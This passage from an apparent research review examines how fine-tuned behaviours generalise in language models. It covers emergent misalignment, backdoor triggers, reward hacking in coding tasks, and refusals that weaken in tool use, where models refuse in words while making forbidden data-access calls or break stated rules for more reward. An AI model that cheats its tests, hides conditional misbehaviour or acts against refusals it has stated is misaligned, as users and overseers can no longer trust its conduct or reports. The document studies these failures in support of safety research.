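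A general rule only has to encode the behaviour. A conditional rule must also encode the cue and a switch that connects the cue to the behaviour. If every training example shows the behaviour, both rules predict the data equally well, and the general rule wins because it is shorter. But suppose that only a share q of the examples contain the cue and show the behaviour, while the rest show the opposite. A rule that ignores the cue then pays at least H(q) bits per example, the entropy from the earlier discussion of contrast data. The conditional rule becomes the cheaper one when

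N > (L_cue + L_switch) / H(q)

In a hypothetical case, the cue and the switch together take 3,000 bits. If 20% of the training examples contain the cue, the conditional rule becomes the better option after about 4,200 examples. If only 1% do, it needs about 37,000. If the network already represents the cue and connecting it to the behaviour takes only 300 bits, 420 examples are enough when 20% contain the cue. Language models learn to distinguish languages, formats and topics during pretraining, so many of the cues that matter for safety may require almost no extra bits.

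Marty and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, where small networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5. In one version, the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another version, watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but using them meant memorising many patterns that differed between sources of data. These networks used shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more data. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

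The watermark result resembles a learned condition, because identifying an image's source helps the network. It suggests that more data can make a model more dependent on context if the data reward that dependence. However, these networks started from random weights, and real training doesn't search directly for the shortest description. Fine-tuning a language model starts from a network that already contains many rules, so what matters is how much that network has to change.

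A related result helps to measure simplicity inside a network. In the code that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct, a rule has the length

log₂ [ Vol(W) / V(ε) ]

where Vol(W) is the volume of all possible parameter settings and V(ε) is the volume of those that implement the rule to within an error ε. A rule that fills a thousandth of the volume costs about 10 bits, and one that fills a millionth costs about 20. A simple rule in this sense needs less precise parameters, so random changes to them should damage it less. In language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found that models with a higher estimated complexity of this kind were usually harder to compress.

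### Narrow and general bad advice

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares a general rule with a conditional one in a language model. In early results from the project, a chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Every example was medical, so the data fitted a rule limited to medicine and a general rule equally well.

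It was difficult to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. When the researchers added good advice from other domains, the model still became broadly misaligned even when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. The broad misalignment disappeared when they mixed bad and good advice at a ratio of one to twelve, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. In other experiments, mixing insecure code with ordinary chat taught the model a much clearer condition, perhaps because the difference in format made the condition easier to learn.

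The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's token probabilities differ from the original chat model's. The researchers computed it on questions from other domains, such as finance, that closely resembled the medical questions and had both good and bad answers. With a large weight λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

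With smaller values of λ, the models sometimes showed no broad misalignment until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. Training had still strengthened the general trait, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to notice. For the main comparison, the researchers therefore used penalties strong enough that scaling did not bring out the trait.

They compared narrow and general solutions in three forms, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One was a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The others were small adapters, sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed, of rank 1 and rank 32. (A higher rank allows more complicated changes.)

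To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's parameters up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed larger parameters to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions. To measure stability, they replaced part of each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

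At every noise level ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more. The volume argument predicts this for a more complicated rule, though adding noise around a single solution only roughly measures the volume the rule fills.

When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solutions, the steering vector and the adapters all reverted to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Training on the medical data alone therefore did not preserve the narrow rule.

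The lower loss of the general solution is surprising, because a solution limited to medical questions would fit the data equally well if it identified them perfectly. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the model sometimes fails to identify a medical question, and each failure adds heavily to the loss. Suppose the general model gives every demonstrated answer a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. A conditional model might give 98% when it identifies the subject, but only 0.1% in the one case in fifty when it doesn't. Its average loss would then be 0.23 bits, even though it does better on most examples. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because medical questions should be easy for a language model to identify, and since all the examples were medical, the model could have learned to favour bad advice in unclear cases.

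The general trait may also be easy to learn because pretraining has already built it, so fine-tuning only has to make it more likely to appear. Soligo and colleagues report that the general solution is more influential than the narrow one on pretraining data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four open-weight models amplified internal features related to jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

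### Other traits, other formats and refusal

These findings may not carry over to refusal. A model can give bad advice everywhere without distinguishing between requests, but refusing properly requires separating harmful requests from harmless ones. With tools, the model must also identify and avoid harmful calls. Refusing harmful requests in general may therefore be a more complicated rule than writing apologetic replies. Safety training also usually happens alongside training on harmless tasks, which can reward behaviour that depends on a condition. Soligo and colleagues' bad medical advice data did not include contrasting harmless examples.

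Even among unwanted traits, some spread much further than others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and compared how often each trait appeared inside and outside the training domain. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_outside) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_inside)

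where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher slope β means that the trait outside the domain increases faster as the model learns it inside. For flattery, the points lay close to the line where both rates are equal, so the trait spread almost completely. Unsafe advice generally spread less, by an amount that depended on the two domains.

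The slope for unsafe advice hardly changed with the adapter's rank or with weight decay, a common method of keeping parameters small. If training favours general rules because they need smaller parameters, stronger weight decay might be expected to increase the spread. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because the settings tested may have been too mild to matter. Training only the last three layers had a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the slope for all ten pairs of domains compared with training every layer, typically by 0.28. The choice of layers therefore affects how far unsafe advice spreads, but it made little difference for flattery.

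Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 ordinary prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts further away drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This gradual decline resembles the overlap calculation for coverage gaps more than it resembles a switch between personas. They chose the best layer for each combination, which somewhat inflates the correlation.

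Format mattered even when the content was the same. In one example, bad advice about donating blood was rewritten as a short program that gave the same wrong answer. On ordinary questions, models trained on the code versions showed 52.5% less misalignment on average than models trained on the advice versions. The internal directions associated with misalignment also differed: in one model, those from medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Soligo and colleagues had found that different datasets led to the same direction, but this seems to hold mainly when the datasets have similar formats. If refusals behave the same way, moving from chat to structured tool calls could weaken them considerably, even if the model had learned no condition limiting refusals to chat.

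Other surface features can distort such experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, and attributes most of this recovery to differences in response length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

It is also hard to predict how training other traits will affect refusal. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one trait at a time, from a set of 24 that included compliance with harmful requests, and measured the effect on the others. Supervised fine-tuning for cooperation raised this compliance by an average of 0.84 standard deviations across three models, and fine-tuning for risk-seeking raised it by 0.65. Both results show that refusals can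 weaken when training strengthens a harmless trait, though neither is a failure of refusals to transfer between contexts.

Side effects also depended on the training method, with a correlation of only 0.42 between those of supervised fine-tuning and those of reinforcement learning. The best predictor of supervised fine-tuning's side effects was the side effects of the same training on other models (0.71), while forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the unpredictability may be due to chance.

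### Goblins outside the Nerdy persona

A behaviour can also spread when developers want it to stay local. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in deployed models. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reinforcement learning reward for this style favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

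A habit can spread across contexts and still be much more common in one of them. Nerdy conversations produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Suppose mentions rise from 1% to 10% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Mentions are still 100 times as common with the prompt, but both contexts have gained about the same amount in log-odds. By that measure, the effect of the reward transferred almost completely, and the difference in level existed before training.

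Part of the habit's spread to later models may also have come from training examples in other contexts. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

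### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's default persona influences its behaviour in every context, while other prompts add local personas on top. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts, whereas training under a distant prompt mostly changes a local persona.

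An experiment on refusal motivated the idea. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. With a system prompt instructing it to refuse such requests, the trained model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. The original model also still refused about 24% of the harmful requests under a prompt instructing it to accept everything.

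To test the explanation more broadly, the researchers fine-tuned 120 models, combining two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The base models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and reward hacking. They measured the narrowness of each result as

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(o; s) over other prompts o

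where B(o; s) is how strongly a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour under prompt o. The average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. For example, a model trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, for a narrowness of 16.6 points. The measure compares levels after training, so unlike the transfer ratio it doesn't subtract what the model did before.

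Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured each prompt's distance from the default persona. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token and compared the averages. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This evidence is correlational, and persona may not explain it. A prompt that changes the model's activations a lot is also a strong cue. In the toy model of fixed prompts, strong cues take a larger share of what the model learns, which would produce the same correlation without any hierarchy of personas. Zhao and colleagues use distance as a guide to which prompts will give narrower results, not to estimate how far a behaviour will spread.

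They then used activation patching to find where in the input the learned behaviour depended on the prompt. They replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activations with those of the original model, one layer at a time, and observed how the output changed. They did this either at the tokens of the system prompt and the start of the user's turn, or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same under every prompt.

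Patching the system-prompt positions tended to remove more of the behaviour than patching the assistant-header positions in models with narrow behaviours, and less in models with broad ones. For example, patching the header at layer 16 reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46% in a model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt. Patching is an intervention, so it shows that these activations contribute to the behaviour. The link between their position and narrowness is only a correlation across models, but we would expect it if narrow training creates a component that responds to the prompt.

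### Making a behaviour broader or narrower

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model without a system prompt and then again with one. The behaviour taught in the second stage usually spread further than it would have without the first stage. For cases where both stages taught the same behaviour, the table shows how often it appeared under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

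| Behaviour | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

A high final rate is expected, because the first stage had already spread the behaviour. But in the goblin experiment, training under the second prompt added more than 20 points outside that prompt when it followed the first stage, and had almost no effect there by itself. Earlier training on a different behaviour could also help. First teaching the model to mention goblins reduced the narrowness of later training in agreeing with wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

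In a second experiment, the researchers targeted distance more directly by training the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a playful mentor prompt as it would without any system prompt. This reduced the distance between the playful prompt and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014. In later training under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero for reward hacking, and from 26.0 to 5.6 points for agreeing with wrong answers.

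The same change reduced the narrowness of goblin mentions only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so distance can't be the whole explanation. In a comparison, bringing two unrelated personas closer together hardly changed the playful prompt's distance but still reduced the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers from 26.0 to 16.9. Training a model to answer the same way with and without a prompt also teaches it to ignore the prompt. Earlier training can therefore change how far a behaviour spreads, but these interventions don't isolate persona as the cause.

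This experiment used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and mentions of goblins stayed much more local than OpenAI's account would suggest. However, OpenAI observed equal proportional growth, while narrowness measures a difference in levels. Zhao and colleagues also used supervised examples that all mentioned goblins, and they did not feed the model's answers back into later training.

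Their last intervention, persona-preserving regularization, aims to stop unwanted spread. While the model learns a behaviour under one prompt, a KL penalty keeps its responses under the default prompt close to those of the original model. For models trained to reward hack under the helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty reduced hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 87.1% to 24.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Hacking under the training prompt stayed about as common.

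Soligo and colleagues' penalty works the same way, but it preserves the model's behaviour on other subjects rather than under another prompt. Both penalties resemble the case in the toy model where examples without the cue repeat the model's starting behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that mixing in contrast data, in the form of the original model's answers under the default prompt, worked about as well as the KL penalty.

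The researchers also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, where Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could cheat by writing its own test function. The table shows results averaged over three training runs, with hacking given as a range over four test prompts. Accuracy was measured with a prompt that describes an expert Python programmer. Every method except inoculation prompting also used that prompt in training.

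| Method | Reward hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 45.4% |
| Ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 40.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | at most 0.2% | 44.2% |

The persona-preserving penalty prevented nearly all hacking while keeping most of the improvement in accuracy. But hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, so this result doesn't show that the penalty confined a learned behaviour. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the model less likely to try the cheat, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it. They ran this test on only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and all their contexts were fixed system prompts, so we don't yet know whether the method works on much larger models or when the context includes tools.

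### When a condition wins

Under the description-length argument, learning a condition has no advantage when the prompt is constant throughout training. Constant prompts still often make behaviour partly conditional, because gradient descent doesn't move everything the model has learned into the shortest rule, as in the toy model of fixed prompts. The trained behaviour is often broad but somewhat stronger when the prompt is present.

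In their backdoor experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, each with the same trigger sentence as the system prompt. They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions, with the trigger and under five other prompts.

| Trigger | Ordinary training: with trigger | Other prompts | KL penalty: with trigger | Other prompts |
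|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number string | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Random code string | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Future date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

With ordinary training, most of the misalignment spread beyond meaningless triggers such as the number string, as we would expect if the general rule is easier to learn. The unusual persona confined more of it, probably because the model already responds strongly to instructions to play a character. When training penalised changes in behaviour under the default prompt, each of the four triggers effectively switched the misalignment on and off. The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but its effect extended to other prompts.

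Refusals learned in ordinary chat should be close to the default persona, so by Zhao and colleagues' account they should spread widely, including to agents. Weak refusals in tool use are then harder to explain by missing coverage alone, unless refusing with tools requires skills that chat doesn't teach. But training on harmless tool tasks can act somewhat like the KL penalty, because it repeatedly reinforces compliance when tools are present. If the model judges harmfulness imperfectly, more of this data makes it more likely that the benefits of making refusal depend on whether tools are present will outweigh the drawbacks.

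## Refusals that hold in conversation and fail in tool use

Cartagena and Teixeira made the widest measurements of unsafe tool use in frontier models. They tested six models current in February 2026 as assistants in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools. Users asked for restricted data, either directly or under a pretext such as an emergency. The system prompt was neutral, contained extra safety instructions, or encouraged the model to call tools proactively. They scored 17,420 interactions, including about 3,900 legitimate requests used as controls.

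Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden and whether the final reply was a refusal. Each percentage in the table is a share of the interactions in which the request was illegitimate.

| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging | Forbidden call, but refusal in words: neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
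| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

In most failures, the model made a forbidden call without refusing in words. With the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 made a forbidden call in 77% of interactions, and did so while refusing in words in only 7%. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself most often. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of its refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

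Claude scored high mostly because it rarely used tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions. DeepSeek scored better when encouraged to use tools because it then used them less, which nobody has explained. Among neutral-prompt interactions with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model. These figures are low partly because any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden in four of the six domains.

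### Coverage and cues within one interaction

When a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden call in the same interaction, the system prompt, tools and user's request are the same for the refusal and the call. A coverage gap would then mean that training left out a kind of output rather than a kind of prompt. The overlap calculation would use two log-odds for the same prompt, one for refusing in the reply and one for not making the call. If the model had learned a gate, the cue would be something present only when it writes a call, such as the markers that open a structured call.

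The contexts are not quite identical, however, because the benchmark scores the first reply after the last tool call, when the model has already seen what the tool returned. It may have looked up patient records, recognised them as private and declined to pass them on. With the safety prompt, 167 of the 219 contradictions between words and actions involved a single forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but we would also expect one query followed by a refusal if the records themselves prompted the refusal. Training that taught models not to disclose private data, but not when to avoid looking it up, could produce this pattern without any gate.

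Cartagena and Teixeira suggest a "dual pathway" hypothesis, in which writing text and selecting tool calls are partly separate processes and safety training mainly affected the writing of text. This would explain the failures as a gap in training coverage, but they present it as untested. Their results limit how separate the processes can be, because a few sentences of safety instructions reduced forbidden calls in all six models. With these instructions, the share of interactions in which GPT-5.2 used no tools rose from 22% to 67%. The models could therefore hold back from calling tools when told to check for authorisation, so a total inability to decline can't explain their failures under the neutral prompt. However, they may have relied on the instructions for a judgement they would not have made themselves.

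Some failures may occur without a gap in training coverage or a condition learned in training. In 222 of 254 unsafe traces, according to a keyword classifier, Claude acknowledged the risk in its reasoning before it acted. In one case, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and then tried to read four sensitive credentials. The system prompt in every experimental condition told models how to respond if a tool call was denied, which implies that something else checks the calls. Claude may have wrongly relied on that check instead of deciding for itself whether to act.

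### Adding tools one step at a time

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) varied the context in four steps to find out which part of an agentic setting weakens refusals. At each step they gave eight open-weight models the same requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with matching tools. They began with plain conversation, then added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, without providing any tools. Next they made tools available but told the model to reply conversationally, and finally they told it to act. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, had added tools and new system prompts to Claude's safety training at the same time.

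| Model | Conversation | Agentic prompt, no tools | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
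| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agentic prompt alone had little consistent effect on refusal rates, but making tools visible lowered them in all eight models. A gate, or learned condition on refusal, would produce this pattern. However, tool definitions also give the model a new way to comply, and if safety training never taught it to decline that option, refusals could drop just as suddenly without a gate. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the researchers measured refusal differently once tools were visible. Without tools, a judge model read the replies, whereas with tools they checked for calls to the functions that the harmful task required.

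Rodríguez and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. When tools were present, they could still easily read from the models' internal activations whether a request was harmful, but the models needed a stronger harm signal before they refused. A gate may have raised the threshold for refusal whenever tools were present. Alternatively, the threshold may have been high everywhere until safety training lowered it only in chat. Telling these apart would require checkpoints from before safety training, and these experiments used finished models.

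The neurons that contributed most to representing harm in chat were partly different from those that contributed most in tool use. This suggests that the computations in the two contexts have limited overlap, as a coverage gap requires. It doesn't rule out a gate, because training on different kinds of data could have produced both a gate and the difference in neurons.

Gupta and colleagues tried to restore the missing refusals. In each of five models, they measured a refusal signal using the difference between average internal activations for harmful and harmless chat requests. The signal was weaker in tool contexts in four models, and in all five, unsafe calls were more likely when it was weaker. They then set the signal in tool contexts to its level for the matching chat request. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models.

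Restoring the refusal signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, though it should have prevented nearly all of them if a gate had merely turned the signal down. Where restoring it helped, the model usually made no call, which is often the right response to a harmful request. Adding enough of the signal to nearly eliminate unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or made the output worse. The signal is also an imperfect measure, since removing it in chat increased refusals in two of the models. The results support a weakened refusal signal as a partial cause, but they don't show whether training tied it to the presence of tools.

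Another test is to train models on more text refusals and see whether they refuse harmful tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models declined harmful tool use more often after training and still used tools for harmless requests. The method did not work cleanly on every model, and each result came from a single run. Even these partial successes are inconsistent with a strict learned condition that blocks all text-trained refusals in tool use. They are consistent with a weaker condition, or with a coverage gap in which text and tool use partly overlap.

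### Refusals in other languages

Languages are a useful comparison for tool use because translating a request doesn't give the model any new way to act. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the internal direction that controls refusal in one safety-aligned language also works in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested languages with less training data, including Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found less consistent transfer. How well a direction worked in other languages depended on how well safety training had worked in the language it came from.

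Researchers disagree about why refusals fail in some languages. The 2025 work attributes the failures to poor internal separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instead concludes that models represent a request as harmful but do not act on that information. This second account resembles what Rodríguez and colleagues found with tools.

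These results complicate the test of forcing a suspected gate open. Suppose that strengthening the refusal signal makes a model refuse in a language where it usually complies. The model evidently has a refusal mechanism that works in that language. But it may not have a component that detects the language and switches refusal off, because training may never have connected harmful requests in that language to the mechanism. The same explanation could apply if the intervention worked in tool use. To show that a gate exists, researchers would also have to find the component that detects the cue.

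### Safety as a harder rule to generalise

Safe behaviour might fail to transfer even with wide coverage and no gate. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the way to do a task safely can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the way to do it at all. They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which the state x of a system changes according to

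xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the cost of different deviations of the state from zero, and a fixed matrix R sets the cost of actions. For each task there is a best controller K(Q), which chooses the action uₜ = K(Q) xₜ. The "unsafe" controller minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. The "safe" one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

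The Lipschitz constant of K, written Lip(K), is the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [ ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) ] · Lip(K_unsafe)

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extreme values of A, B and R coincide. The proof assumes that ‖A‖ is small enough to keep the system well within stability. It also assumes that A, B and D are symmetric and commute with each other and with R, which splits the problem into independent one-dimensional ones. A last technical condition requires A and D to be nonzero in a direction that determines α.

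If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the theorem's first assumption requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26, and the multiplier is 1 / (6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. At 0.25, the multiplier is only 0.67, so the theorem does not show that safety is harder. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently larger with safety, even when the assumptions did not hold.

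The guaranteed gap is largest when ‖A‖ is small and the state quickly fades to zero by itself. The unsafe controller then hardly needs to depend on the task, so part of the gap comes from ordinary control becoming easy.

A higher Lipschitz constant, L, makes it harder for training to cover enough tasks. If an agent handles each new task by copying the controller from the nearest training task, the spacing between training tasks must shrink in proportion to 1/L to keep its worst-case error within a fixed limit. When tasks vary in ten independent ways, doubling L requires about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many training tasks. Real networks generalise better than this, and the theorem bounds only the Lipschitz constant, not the errors on new tasks.

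Slutzky and colleagues therefore measured those errors directly. In one experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to target positions by imitating a teacher. One safe teacher avoided dangerous regions, another withstood hostile forces on the craft, and the unsafe teacher ignored both risks. In another, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B imitated GPT-5.2 on customer-management tasks in a simulated browser. For example, the safe version of GPT-5.2 notified the user before saving personal information and warned about invalid email addresses.

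The table shows how far each learner's actions were from its teacher's. Errors are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids dangerous regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands hostile forces | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
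| Customer management | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On familiar customer-management tasks, the language model imitated both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, its error rose by 9.4 points with the safe teacher and by 1.1 with the unsafe one. But an action that differs from the safe teacher's is not necessarily dangerous. The comparison may also have made safety harder to learn than necessary, because GPT-5.2 had the safety requirements in its prompt, while the learner received only the task, the browser pages and the earlier commands, and had to infer the rules from examples.

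Even with wide coverage and no gate, this explanation predicts that new tasks would cause more safety errors than failures of basic competence. The errors should be most common where the safe way of doing a task differs most from the ways the model learned in training. No single cue should switch them on or off, and adding training tasks should reduce them only gradually. The model might also apply a safety rule incorrectly rather than return to its earlier behaviour.

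Inherent difficulty would better explain why agents mishandle permissions during legitimate work, where they have to work out which records they may retrieve or which approval is still valid. It fits the lost refusals that Gupta and colleagues measured less well, because their models had already refused a matching request in chat and, with tools, often only had to avoid making the call.

### Transfer between kinds of agentic task

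Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied such permissions by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. For example, the agent had to publish test results that applied to the current version of the program in a software-repair task, and stay within an allowance in a resource-allocation task. Some agents learned from the task reward alone, while others also received a penalty if they had broken a rule at any point.

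Two of the agents trained only on software repair, one with the penalty and one without it. A profitable violation breaks a rule and earns more than any permitted strategy could. On 32 new allocation tasks, the agent trained without the penalty committed profitable violations in 45.2% of restricted runs, compared with 27.4% for the agent trained with it and 32.3% for the starting model. Most of the 17.8-point difference between the two agents therefore came from avoiding the increase caused by training on task reward alone. The agent trained with the penalty and the starting model had the same number of violations overall, 39 in 62 runs each.

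The transfer ratio depends heavily on the baseline here. The starting model broke a rule in only one of 48 software repair runs, so safety training had almost nothing to improve, and a ratio based on that model would mean little. Comparing the two trained agents isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalty reduced violations from 48 in 48 runs to none on software repair, and from 46 to 39 in 62 runs on allocation, a drop of about 11 percentage points. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.11, even though both tasks used tools.

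Transfer was stronger when Shen trained other agents on resource tasks, including one with limits on external requests, and tested them on preparing a release while the owner changed the rules for valid evidence. The starting model finished safely in 67% of runs, the agent trained on task reward alone in 53%, and the agent trained with the penalty in 89%. When the owner also withdrew and later restored permission to use an outside service, the rates fell to 42%, 45% and 56%. All the training used tools, so a difference between chat and tool use can't explain why transfer was uneven. Transfer may depend on how much the tasks overlap or how hard their rules are to apply.

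The agent trained with the penalty on resource tasks also learned a condition that people want, which was to adjust its external requests to the limit it was given. With a tight limit, it finished the job safely in 92% of runs, compared with 73% for the starting model. With a higher limit, it made more requests than the tight limit allowed but stayed within the higher one in 94% of runs. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the higher one, and the higher limit let it complete all the available work.

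This behaviour followed the meaning of the permission more than its wording. Shen tested three limits on the agent, each in two wordings. The agent trained with the penalty made one profitable violation in 288 runs, compared with 10 for the starting model and 135 for the agent trained on task reward alone. The penalty-trained agent also mostly respected separate limits for each account, a kind of rule absent from its training, with 3 profitable violations in 96 runs. By contrast, small changes in wording could switch Claude Haiku 4.5's false rebuttals of simple sums on or off. Every task in Shen's tests stated its rules, so these results don't show whether the agent would respect an unstated limit.

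## Experiments that separate the two explanations

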